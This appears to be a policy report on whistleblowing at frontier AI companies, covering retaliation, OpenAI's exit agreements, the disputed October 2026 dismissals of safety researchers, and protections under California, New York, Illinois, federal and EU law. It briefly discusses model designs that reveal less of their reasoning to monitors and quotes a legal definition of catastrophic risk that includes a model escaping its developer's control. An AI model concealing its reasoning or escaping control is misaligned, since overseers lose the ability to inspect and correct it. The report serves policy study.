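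Successful internal reports rarely become public, which makes it hard to compare companies. Suppose two AI companies each receive 100 serious safety reports. The first acts on 90, and five of the ten people it ignores go to the press. The second acts on only 50, but its staff are more cautious, and five of the 50 people it ignores go to the press. The public sees five ignored reports at each company, although an employee at the first has much better reason to report internally.

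AIWI's finding that people report outside the company after internal channels fail would be true at both companies, so it can't show how often those channels fail.

A lack of leaks or known cases is just as hard to interpret. In its notes on good practice, the institute treats a low number of leaks as a sign that a company deals with problems internally. By July 2026, it knew of no whistleblowing or retaliation cases at Anthropic since the summer of 2025. Anthropic may handle reports well, or staff may be too afraid to report or think it would be pointless.

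There are few public examples of a frontier company acting on an internal safety report. This is only weak evidence that companies rarely do so, because a company that publicized such a case would have to admit to the problem, and the employee who reported it might not want the attention.

The companies could settle much of this by publishing outcome figures, as AIWI asks them to. It would be most useful to know how many safety reports they confirmed, what they changed in response and how long that took. AIWI notes that large companies such as Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens already publish annual whistleblowing statistics. The number of reports means little by itself, since a company may receive few because it has few problems or because staff don't trust the channel. It would help to include how many of the people who reported would do so again. A company that receives only three or four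 safety reports a year could combine the figures for several years, so that colleagues can't work out who made the reports.

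## Fear of retaliation

Retaliation is any harm done to someone for reporting a concern, from dismissal to quiet exclusion from projects. To prove it, an insider has to show that the harm happened and that her report was the reason. The reason is usually harder to prove, because the people who know it are unlikely to admit it.

### Forms of retaliation

| Form | Proving the harm | Proving the reason |
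|---|---|---|
| Dismissal | Easy | Hard if the company has another plausible reason |
| Subtle exclusion | Hard | Very hard |
| Loss of unvested shares | Easy | As hard as for the dismissal that caused it |
| Loss of vested shares | Easy | Easier if a contract makes the shares depend on silence |
| Exclusion from the industry | Hard | Very hard |
| Legal threats | Easy if they are in writing | Fairly easy, since the letter usually names the conduct |
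| Loss of a work visa | Easy | As hard as for the dismissal that caused it |

Most employees in the United States work "at will", so an employer can dismiss them without giving a reason. If the evaluator who reported the skipped tests loses her job a month later, the company can cite her performance or a reorganisation, or give no explanation.

Subtle exclusion leaves even less evidence, because nobody records which meetings an employee wasn't told about. Her manager might also give her less computing power, which researchers at a frontier company need for almost every experiment. She then runs fewer experiments, produces fewer results and gets a worse performance review. If the company dismisses her for poor performance, its records will appear to justify the decision, even though the company caused the problem.

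An employee who is dismissed for reporting a safety concern can lose shares that have not yet vested, and the size of the loss depends on how long she has worked there. Suppose she joined with a promise of $2 million in shares that vest evenly over four years. If the company dismisses her after 18 months, she keeps $750,000 and loses $1.25 million. Someone who leaves before the first shares vest loses all of them, as Jacob Coxon did when he resigned from Anthropic. A company normally can't take back vested shares, but shares in a private company can be hard to sell without its cooperation, and it can hurt a former employee by leaving her out of a sale.

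A foreign employee who is dismissed can also lose her right to stay in the country. A researcher on an H-1B, a common US visa for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days after her job ends to find another sponsor, change her immigration status or leave. The company can also put pressure on her while she still works there, for example by delaying her permanent residence paperwork, and she would struggle to tell whether the delay was deliberate.

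Exclusion from the industry is a serious threat because there are so few frontier companies. A few private phone calls could stop most of them from hiring a whistleblower, and rejected applicants rarely learn why.

### What staff fear

One respondent to AIWI's 2025 survey expected subtle, indirect consequences from using the official channels rather than dismissal. This expectation is reasonable, since harassment was somewhat more common than unjust dismissal in Beri and Baker's 30 cases of known whistleblowers. A law or policy that only stops companies from dismissing whistleblowers would do little for this respondent.

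Movchan Agency asked the "AI workers" in its survey why they had stayed silent in meetings. According to Mousicos, 42% said they feared that the industry would blacklist them, and 40% feared losing equity or vesting. The wording suggests that Movchan put this question only to the 82% who had stayed silent. If so, about 34% and 33% of all respondents reported these fears. At least 18% of those who answered named neither fear.

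The two answers may overlap with a fear of dismissal, because an employee who loses her job usually loses her unvested shares too. The respondents don't seem indifferent to the dangers of AI, since 72% said they would support a memorandum to pause AI capabilities. It is unclear whether these or the survey's other results apply to frontier staff.

Blacklisting may be less complete than people fear. The evaluation nonprofit METR hired the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in 2026, around the time OpenAI suspected him of leaking its secrets. He denies leaking them. But Greenblatt came from another nonprofit, so we can't tell from his case whether a frontier company would hire someone a competitor had dismissed.

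### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, and that those who refused could lose their vested shares. The agreement also forbade signers from mentioning that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left in April because he no longer trusted OpenAI to act responsibly, refused to sign. He expected to lose shares that he said made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

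OpenAI reversed its position within days of the report. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and said he hadn't known about the provision. He said the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares and would not do so. OpenAI then removed the non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from them. Kokotajlo therefore stood to keep his shares, but he couldn't have known that when he refused to sign.

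OpenAI's exit agreements, which put departing employees' shares at risk, are the best-documented case of financial pressure on AI staff, because the terms were in writing and OpenAI apologised for them. The case is also unusual because the threat could work without the company ever carrying it out. If Altman is right that nobody lost any shares, there are no losses to count, and the people who signed and stayed quiet had agreed not to disclose the agreement.

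The dispute continued after the reversal. Kokotajlo signed the "Right to Warn" letter in June, and in July OpenAI whistleblowers told the SEC that they had filed a complaint over the company's severance and nondisclosure agreements, which they considered illegal, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). They also objected that staff needed the company's consent to give federal authorities confidential information, and the promise not to take people's shares didn't resolve that objection.

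OpenAI responded that its whistleblower policy safeguarded employees' rights to make protected disclosures, and that it had already changed its exit process. Senator Chuck Grassley was not satisfied and wrote to ask the company whether it was silencing staff. He also raised a report that OpenAI had rushed safety tests of GPT-4 Omni despite employees' concerns. According to Press Herald, the company replied that it "didn't cut corners" but recognised that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

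### What timing can show

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a safety executive who had opposed a product launch only weeks before. OpenAI says it dismissed her for another reason. How strongly the timing suggests retaliation depends on how often she objected to launches. If she objected often, a dismissal at any time would probably have come soon after an objection.

Suppose that out of 100 dismissals of safety executives, 10 are retaliation for an objection in the previous month and 90 have other causes. If safety executives object to something in half of all months, which is plausible since it is part of their job, then 45 of the 90 ordinary dismissals will also follow an objection by coincidence. That makes 55 dismissals that look suspicious, of which only 10, or 18%, are retaliation. But if they object in only one month out of 20, just 4.5 of the ordinary dismissals will look suspicious,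 and the share of retaliation rises to

10 ÷ (10 + 4.5) ≈ 69%.

The numbers are invented, and nobody outside OpenAI knows the real ones. The timing would be much stronger evidence of retaliation if the objection was unusual for her or angered someone who could fire her. The January case gives colleagues a reason to worry, but outsiders have too little information to judge who is right.

### The October 2026 dismissals

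OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on October 1, 2026. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

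The fullest account of what led to the dismissals is Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a republished Wall Street Journal report. Many current AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and safety researchers read this reasoning for signs of trouble. In the summer of 2026, some AI company staff discussed new model designs that would reason for longer while writing less down. Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni circulated it on OpenAI's Slack and by August had helped write a similar one. He says OpenAI authorised him to discuss this with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets first. METR also contracted Greenblatt to help read the Hugging Face logs, so Korbak was in touch with him too, through Slack and the encrypted messaging app Signal.

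On September 1, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security team called in several employees, including these three, whom it asked to unlock their personal phones. The team found that some of them had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete automatically. A week later, OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings.

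OpenAI has said little about why it fired the three safety researchers. It told AFP on October 1 that they had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures", and later told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct. Its longest statement came on October 9 and was printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. In it, OpenAI's research leaders said that the breach went beyond what the three had described in public, that the company forgives good-faith mistakes, and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

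Korbak, Wang and Balesni had published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies the day before. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they deny being the source of the article and point out that it damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. They believe they stayed within their job mandates, and they say OpenAI was still writing the rules for the Hugging Face investigation while it was under way.

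| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer | OpenAI's public response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR, and his use of unapproved channels | Talking to METR was his job | Signal was not approved, but was not the only reason |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He had permission and removed sensitive details | It doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns or speaking out |
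| Wang | Repeatedly accessing an executive's email | IT had not removed access she had for recruiting; she opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes | It had no problem with the access itself |

The three say OpenAI gave these reasons only in conversation, so the second column depends on their memory and honesty. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Balesni invited the company to write to them with any specific concerns but did not expect it to, because he considers the stated grounds a pretext.

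### The contact with outside evaluators

The two sides agree that Korbak and Balesni were in contact with Greenblatt, and neither Korbak nor Balesni denies using disappearing messages. The two sides disagree about whether anyone passed on confidential information and what the rules allowed.

The deleted messages make it very hard to settle whether the researchers leaked anything, because OpenAI can't use them to prove a leak and the researchers can't use them to disprove one. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice, and many people in Silicon Valley do use them. Whether someone sees the deletions as ordinary caution or a cover-up will depend on how much they already trust the researchers.

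It is also unclear whether OpenAI objected to the contact itself or only to how it took place. According to AFP's report of the October 1 statement, published in The Standard as *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*, the alleged violations included work involving an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. About a week later, OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR when it spoke to Forlini. Both accounts could be accurate if the company objected to private messages with someone working for METR but not to METR itself. The difference is important for staff deciding how to talk to an evaluator, and OpenAI has not explained it.

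Koch and his two co-authors argue in Fortune that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly dismissed three people for allegedly doing so. They note that the dismissals came two days after the company signed a White House accord that included a commitment to outside auditing. The contrast is striking, but they are writing as advocates, and they don't consider that the three may have broken a reasonable rule. A company can welcome auditors and still require staff to use approved channels, particularly for model designs. Anthropic excluded model designs when it agreed in October to give METR "employee-like access", because it thought they were especially likely to leak.

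There is some evidence that criticism alone did not lead to the dismissals. On September 10, Balesni posted that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. The next day, Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and "very happy" to be allowed to say so, and neither lost his job that week. By the researchers' own count, 394 OpenAI employees had signed the *Pacing the Frontier* petition, and OpenAI did not dismiss them all.

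But signing a petition is much safer than pressing senior colleagues to let outsiders see more. Korbak says he had argued inside OpenAI that METR would not get enough access, while a vice president wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property. The three were also campaigning against model designs that could be commercially valuable. If OpenAI wanted to retaliate against anyone, people in their position would be more likely targets than the hundreds who signed.

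The firings may also have been a mistake. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that Balesni partly hoped the cause was only a badly executed investigation, combined with paranoia and lack of sleep after a difficult summer. OpenAI had reason to worry about security. Weeks earlier, police had arrested a man accused of bugging a meeting room at the company, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. If investigators wrongly concluded that the three had leaked secrets, OpenAI could have treated them unfairly without meaning to punish them for their views on safety.

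The 2024 dismissal of another OpenAI researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, was similar. OpenAI accused him of a leak, and he said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. The two disputes could mean that OpenAI uses leak investigations against safety staff, or that safety staff break information rules more often because they talk to outsiders more than other employees do.

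It is unclear whether the three researchers were whistleblowers in their contacts with outsiders. Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives called them "apparent whistleblowers" in a letter to Altman on October 29, but the researchers say in their defence that they gave nobody outside the company anything confidential. The term fits them better for the concerns they raised inside OpenAI.

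The letter, led by Greg Casar of Texas, asks OpenAI to answer 11 sets of questions by November 13. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that the members want to know what information the three shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. They also ask whether OpenAI has dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They distrust OpenAI partly because two employees had reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring months before the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI left this out of its reply to an earlier letter from Casar.

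The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to end its work with outside evaluators. So far it has not. Later in October, OpenAI said it had run a pilot in which staff from METR and Redwood Research assessed its safety systems from inside the company. However, METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share.

### How a disputed dismissal deters colleagues

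Colleagues don't need to believe that a dismissal was retaliation to become more afraid. Suppose an OpenAI employee thought in September that raising a serious concern with an outside evaluator carried a 1% risk of dismissal. In October she reads both sides and concludes that OpenAI is probably telling the truth, but that there is a 40% chance the three suffered retaliation. If they did, she puts her own risk at 10%. If they didn't, the rules on talking to outsiders are still less clear than she thought, and she might break one by accident, so she puts it at 3%. Her overall estimate is now

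0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 3% = 5.8%.

That is almost six times what it was before. If she was willing to accept a risk of up to 5%, she would have spoken up in September but will now stay silent, even though she thinks the company is more likely to be right than wrong.

OpenAI can't easily reassure an employee who fears retaliation. Publishing its evidence about the three dismissed researchers might reveal trade secrets or private details about them, and the company says it generally keeps employment matters private. Its promise to forgive good-faith mistakes helps only if she knows what the company counts as good faith, since the dismissed researchers also thought they had acted in good faith.

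The researchers' own warnings may add to the fear. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that Wang told her former colleagues "you could be next" if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups. She was urging them to take a stand, but someone with a mortgage and unvested shares could reasonably decide to stay quiet. Publicity puts pressure on a company to treat the next person who raises concerns better, but it also makes the earlier dismissals more widely known.

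Direct evidence of such a chilling effect is limited. Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that colleagues had said they were afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. His account is second-hand, and he is in dispute with the company, though he is also the sort of person frightened colleagues would confide in. OpenAI's research leaders say that critical debates about safety still happen there every day. The two accounts can both be true if staff still argue freely among themselves but avoid outsiders. Some may also have moved to safer ways of speaking. The people at OpenAI and Anthropic who talked to Axios in November did so anonymously.

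Even strong evidence of fear would not show that OpenAI had retaliated, because colleagues who can't see the investigation file would be afraid whether the three had leaked secrets, broken a minor rule or done nothing wrong. The fact that all three had raised safety concerns is also weak evidence of retaliation. If 90% of safety staff had raised a concern in the previous few months, three picked at random would all have done so about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

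The researchers' contact with outside evaluators was rarer and so looks more suspicious, but an honest leak investigation would also have started with the people who talked to outsiders. OpenAI's treatment of employees who broke the same rules for other reasons would be better evidence. The researchers' case would look much stronger if, for example, a salesperson had received only a warning for discussing confidential matters with a customer in disappearing Signal messages. If OpenAI had dismissed the salesperson too, its own account would be easier to believe.

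## What the law protects

An employee who thinks her company dismissed her for reporting a safety problem can sue, and a court can order the company to produce records that outsiders would otherwise never see. But first she has to show that the law protected her report. Laws against retaliation differ on five points:

1. Whom they protect. Some cover every employee, others only people with particular duties, and many leave out contractors or former staff.
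2. What the report can be about. A danger may be enough, or the company may have to have broken a law.
3. How good her grounds must be.
4. Who may receive the report.
5. What a court can do about retaliation, and who has to prove what.

An evaluator has to satisfy all of the first four conditions. Even if she has excellent evidence that her company broke the law, she may have no protection if she gives it to the wrong person.

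The main laws can protect a whistleblower even if she turns out to be wrong. Most require a reasonable belief, which means roughly that she honestly believed what she reported and that a sensible person with her knowledge could have believed it too. Suppose an engineer finds no results for a required test in the shared database, nobody on the team knows when it ran, and she reports that it was skipped. If the results later turn up on someone's laptop, her belief was still reasonable. If she had only heard a joke about the test at lunch, a court might well decide that she had no reasonable grounds.

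### California's protection for safety staff

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) specifically protects staff at frontier AI developers, but only "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An evaluator who tests models for dangerous abilities almost certainly qualifies, while a product engineer who builds the app around the model does not. The definition doesn't mention former employees, and according to a California Legislature analysis, amendments to the bill removed contractors.

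A covered employee can report a violation of the act or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

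Many serious dangers fall outside this definition. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, from the think tank LawAI, gives the example of a model that offers extremely effective guidance on building conventional explosives for terrorist attacks. LawAI was criticising an earlier draft, but the list still doesn't include conventional explosives. Harms that build up over many separate incidents don't count either.

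In Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical, described earlier, a company releases a model that could carry out cyberattacks causing tens of millions of dollars in damage, and misstates its test results. The damage is far below the act's $1 billion threshold, so an employee who reported only the danger would probably need to show that the attacks could kill or injure more than 50 people. She might do better to report the misstatement, because the act forbids large developers to make materially misleading statements about whether they follow their own safety frameworks.

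The evaluator who knows about the skipped tests can report a violation more easily than a danger. If the developer's safety framework required the tests, she doesn't have to argue about how dangerous the model is. The act's official digest mentions a duty to write, implement and publish a framework, but the enacted text also requires the developer to comply with it. A large developer (one with more than $500 million in annual revenue) that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million.

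A covered employee can report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The list leaves out the Office of Emergency Services, even though that state agency collects reports of critical safety incidents under the same act. California's general whistleblower law covers reports to any government agency, so it probably protects reports to that office too.

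Large developers must also give covered employees a way to report concerns anonymously within the company, and must send the person who reported monthly updates. Every quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, but it need not share a report with an officer or director accused in it. An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the process, but the ban on retaliation applies only if she had reasonable cause for that belief. An employee who reports an honest suspicion with little evidence may not be protected if the company identifies her.

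The remedies are fairly strong. A dismissed employee has to show that her report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a much higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge can order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider how the retaliation might frighten her colleagues. An appeal doesn't suspend that order. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her legal fees.

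### California's protection for everyone else

Staff outside the safety teams have to rely on California Labor Code *§ 1102.5* (2026). It protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe they are disclosing a violation of a law or regulation, but not those who report a danger that breaks no law.

SB 53 made the older rule, section 1102.5, more useful to AI staff. Before 2026, an engineer who reported that her company had skipped a promised safety test would have struggled to name a law it had broken. Now she can cite the company's duty to comply with its framework. SB 53 also expressly preserves the right of other employees to report violations under section 1102.5.

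Suppose a product engineer at a large developer in San Francisco learns that the company launched a model without running a test its framework requires. She tells her manager, and section 1102.5 protects her because he has authority over her. A report to a manager on another team would be protected only if he had authority to investigate or correct the problem. When nothing happens, she writes to the Attorney General, and the section protects that report too.

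Then she calls a journalist. Neither California law lists journalists as recipients, so neither protects this third report. The company still can't lawfully dismiss her for the first two reports, but it may be able to show that it would have dismissed her for the third alone.

She is in a weaker position if the company promised the test only in a blog post. Breaking that promise doesn't breach the framework, so she would have to argue that the post was a misleading statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk. SB 53 exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so the company could reply that it meant the promise when it made it. Her case would be much easier to make if the company had later claimed to have run the test.

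Neither law lists outside evaluators such as METR as recipients of protected reports. For OpenAI staff who are nervous after the October dismissals, this means the law may protect them if they raise a concern with a manager but not if they raise the same concern with METR.

The fine for breaking the older law is up to $10,000 for each act of retaliation, according to Shouse Law Group. That is unlikely to deter a company with billions of dollars in revenue, but an employee can also sue for her own losses, which may be far larger than the fine.

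### New York and Illinois

New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027, without any protection for whistleblowers. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the version signed in December 2025 protected employees, contractors and corporate officers who reported safety concerns, but the amended version signed in March 2026 dropped the whole section. (MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* dates the removal to an earlier amendment, but agrees that the protections are gone.)

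New York's general employment law already protects staff at AI companies, so the loss is smaller than it sounds. Section 740 of the New York Labor Law, *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, covers current and former employees and independent contractors. They need only a reasonable belief that what they report is a violation of the law or a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety".

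The section also forbids an employer to retaliate against a former employee by threatening to contact the immigration authorities about her or by harming her current or future employment. The ban on harming her employment should cover blacklisting, but she would still have to prove that it happened.

But before she goes to a public body, she normally has to try in good faith to tell a supervisor and give the company a reasonable chance to fix the problem. She can skip this step if, for example, the danger is imminent and serious, or she reasonably believes that the company would destroy evidence or that her supervisor already knows and won't act. The product engineer, who told her manager first, should be protected if she gave him enough time to act. A colleague might not be protected if she went straight to the regulator because she vaguely distrusted her manager.

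If the company retaliates against a whistleblower, she has two years to sue and can ask for a jury. The court can reinstate her, award her lost pay, and add punitive damages if the retaliation was wilful or malicious. It can also make her pay the company's legal fees if her claim had no basis, which may deter someone who isn't sure of her case.

The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It copies much of California's protection for safety staff and adds Illinois's emergency management agency to the list of recipients for their reports. But it leaves out California's rules on the burden of proof and temporary relief, and it creates no right to sue under the act.

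The product engineer would rely on Illinois's older Whistleblower Act. It protects any employee who tells a government agency, a supervisor, a senior officer or a board member about a breach of the law or a substantial and specific danger. She needs only a good-faith belief, which is easier to show than a reasonable one. Sayidali and colleagues say that most states protect only reports of legal violations and name New York as the exception, but Illinois is another.

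SB 315 also adds a sentence to the Whistleblower Act that forbids retaliation for disclosing "any violation" of the new AI law in good faith. Unlike the act's main provisions, the sentence doesn't specify who must receive the disclosure, so read literally it could protect a disclosure to a journalist. No court has ruled on it yet, and a judge might decide that disclosures must still go to the usual recipients. The sentence also wouldn't help the product engineer until 2028, when developers in Illinois first have to comply with a framework.

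### Securities law

No federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers in general. LawAI describes a patchwork of laws for particular industries and subjects, such as railroads and food safety. The most useful of these for staff at AI companies has been securities law, which covers deception of investors.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of publicly traded companies, and of those companies' contractors, who report what they reasonably believe is fraud against shareholders or a breach of SEC rules. The protection covers reports to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. Staff at Google and Meta therefore have a protection that staff at privately held companies generally lack.

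The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 can also apply to private companies, but since a 2018 Supreme Court decision it has protected only people who have reported to the SEC. They can receive double back pay if their employer retaliates, and a share of the money if their report leads to large penalties. An SEC rule also bars companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people from reporting to the agency, and OpenAI's whistleblowers relied on this rule in 2024.

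The product engineer can use these laws only if, by skipping the test, the company misled investors about something that mattered to them. If the company had told investors that it tests every model before launch, she might have a case. But the case would have to be about investors' money, even though her concern is public safety.

### The European Union

Article 87 of the EU's AI Act extends the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to people who report breaches of the act. On the act's original timetable, the article applies from August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the act, mainly postpones the duties for high-risk AI systems. Article 87 is not one of those duties, so the postponement alone shouldn't delay it. Anyone relying on the article would still need to check the amended act and their own country's law, because the directive works through national legislation.

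The directive covers a wider group than any of the American laws, including contractors, former staff, job applicants and shareholders. They need reasonable grounds to believe their information is true. They may report to the company or go straight to a public authority, without first telling a supervisor as New York requires. If the employer then punishes them, it has to prove it had a good reason unrelated to the report.

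The directive also protects some disclosures to the press. An engineer in Paris could go to a newspaper if the authority had taken no appropriate action within three months, or up to six in some cases. She could go sooner if she had reasonable grounds to believe that the public was in imminent or manifest danger, or that reporting to the authority would expose her to retaliation or achieve little.

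To use the EU Whistleblower Directive, an engineer would need a breach of the AI Act to report. The act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, so skipping a test could well be a breach. But most people who build frontier models work in California, and an engineer in San Francisco probably could not use the directive against her American employer.

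### The federal bill and preemption

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 22 groups wrote in support of it, including the National Whistleblower Center. The bill was still pending in November 2026. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as must-pass legislation. Sayidali and colleagues think this amendment is the whistleblower bill's best chance of becoming law.

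The bill would protect current and former employees, and the version in the defence bill adds contractors. Those covered could report a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security. The danger would not have to meet California's minimum of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Bullock and Arnold note that the bill also covers security weaknesses that would let a foreign country steal model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. To be protected, people would need only a reasonable belief that what they reported was true.

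Under the bill, staff couldn't sign these rights away. That would address confidentiality agreements broad enough to cover reports to the government. It would also be firmer than OpenAI's promise to drop its exit terms, which the company could reverse. The bill would also stop companies from making staff agree in advance to settle disputes in private arbitration, where the public may never hear of them.

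Sayidali and colleagues support the bill but argue that it and the related proposals don't yet address all the pressures that keep AI insiders quiet. They think Congress could close the gaps with tools it already uses in other federal whistleblower laws. All three writers want stronger protection, so their criticism comes from one side of the debate.

The bill would also protect the product engineer less than its broad wording suggests. If the company skips a test it promised to run, it breaks California law but probably no federal law, so to be protected she would have to show a specific danger without the test results. Wilson and colleagues propose protecting reports of broken commitments, which would solve this problem.

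Congress could also weaken staff's existing protections. By March 2026 the White House was urging it to preempt, or override, state AI laws, according to Cooley. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. General employment laws such as section 1102.5 and New York's section 740 would be more likely to remain in force, because they don't regulate AI.

But section 1102.5 protects the product engineer only because SB 53 makes the skipped test illegal. If Congress overrode the duty to follow a framework and left section 1102.5 alone, she could still report violations, but the skipped test would no longer be one. A draft federal law, the Great American AI Act, has its own whistleblower protections, so Congress might replace some of the protection it removed. Whether staff would gain or lose depends on wording that Congress has not settled.

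### From the manager to the journalist

The table shows when each law would protect the product engineer, assuming she works where the law applies and her company's published framework required the test.

| Law | Report to her manager | Report to a regulator | Report to a journalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No, she is not on a safety team | No | No |
| California, section 1102.5 | Yes | Yes | No |
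| New York, section 740 | If she reasonably believes there is a violation or a specific danger | The same, usually after telling a supervisor | No |
| Illinois, Whistleblower Act | If she believes in good faith that there is a violation or a specific danger | The same | Possibly, from 2028 |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Only for investor fraud at a listed company | The same, to a federal agency | No |
| Dodd-Frank | No | Only if she reports a securities violation to the SEC | No |
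| EU directive | If the test was a duty under the AI Act | The same | Only in limited circumstances |
| Federal bill, not yet law | Only for a substantial and specific danger | The same | No |

In its fourth principle, the "Right to Warn" letter asked companies not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information after other processes have failed. The EU directive comes closest to providing this protection, and American law provides very little of it.

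### The trade-secret objection

Broad whistleblower protection worries AI companies because they have valuable secrets. LawAI points out that if the law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could get a competitor's model weights by hiring someone with access to them. Companies would then have less reason to invest in research. Publishing the details of a dangerous ability could also help attackers reproduce it.

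Lawmakers can answer this objection by limiting who may receive a report. None of the laws above lets an employee give secrets to a competitor, and the American laws give at most uncertain protection to an employee who takes secrets to the press. California also exempts covered employees' reports from its public records law, and officials must consider the risk to trade secrets before passing a report to other parts of government. Such limits seem to be a good answer for confidential reports to a regulator, though a government office can also leak. They don't answer the objection to publication, because competitors and attackers can read whatever is published.

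The product engineer also has few secrets to reveal, since a competitor gains almost nothing from learning that her company skipped a test. The objection is stronger when the report is about how a model works or what it can do.

An employee who reports a safety concern by disclosing confidential information may need protection from a lawsuit as well as from dismissal. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, someone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer is immune from liability for the disclosure only if its purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. Suppose a researcher in New York sends a regulator confidential results showing that a model is dangerous, although the company has broken no law. Section 740 of New York's Labor Law may protect her job, but she can't count on the federal immunity if the company sues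 her for disclosing the secret.

The California Labor Code's whistleblower protection doesn't cover revealing trade secrets. Even someone reporting a clear violation would therefore be wise to describe it without attaching confidential files, at least until a lawyer has looked at them.

### Whether the law changes the decision

Legal protections can only encourage employees to report concerns if they know about them. SB 53 requires developers to inform covered employees of their rights, through a permanent workplace notice or in writing every year. Luskin (2025) criticises the act in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* but credits it with recognising that employees need reminders of their rights. Section 1102.5 protects the product engineer, but SB 53's duty to inform doesn't cover her. Her company could fix this by sending the same notice to all staff.

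One respondent to AIWI's 2025 survey thought that confidentiality agreements ruled out going to the government. If this person works on safety in California, SB 53 now forbids their employer to use a contract to prevent reports that the law protects, but they may not know this.

Slow remedies are also less of an encouragement. Suppose a dismissal would cost an employee $1.25 million in unvested shares, and she thinks she has a 40% chance of winning all of it back in court after three years. The law cuts her expected loss to

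0.6 × $1.25 million = $750,000,

before legal fees and three years of waiting. That is a real improvement, but she may still find the risk too high. If she doesn't know about the law, she will decide as though she stood to lose the full $1.25 million.

A researcher on an H-1B visa who is fired may have only 60 days to find a new sponsor, so winning her job back after three years could be far too late. Temporary relief under SB 53 could help her sooner, but only if she is a covered employee and a judge grants it quickly. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, too short a time to judge how well this relief works.

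From January 1, 2027, California's Attorney General must send the governor and legislature an annual report with anonymised information about the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed. This will provide a little more evidence on whether staff use the act, but it won't show how many employees reported only inside their companies or how many decided not to report at all.

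## The case for a dedicated external channel

Supporters of an external channel for AI safety concerns may be claiming that it would work better than an internal one, or only that staff would be better off with both. An external channel could be worth having even if it worked less well than the internal one.

### Instead of an internal channel, or alongside it

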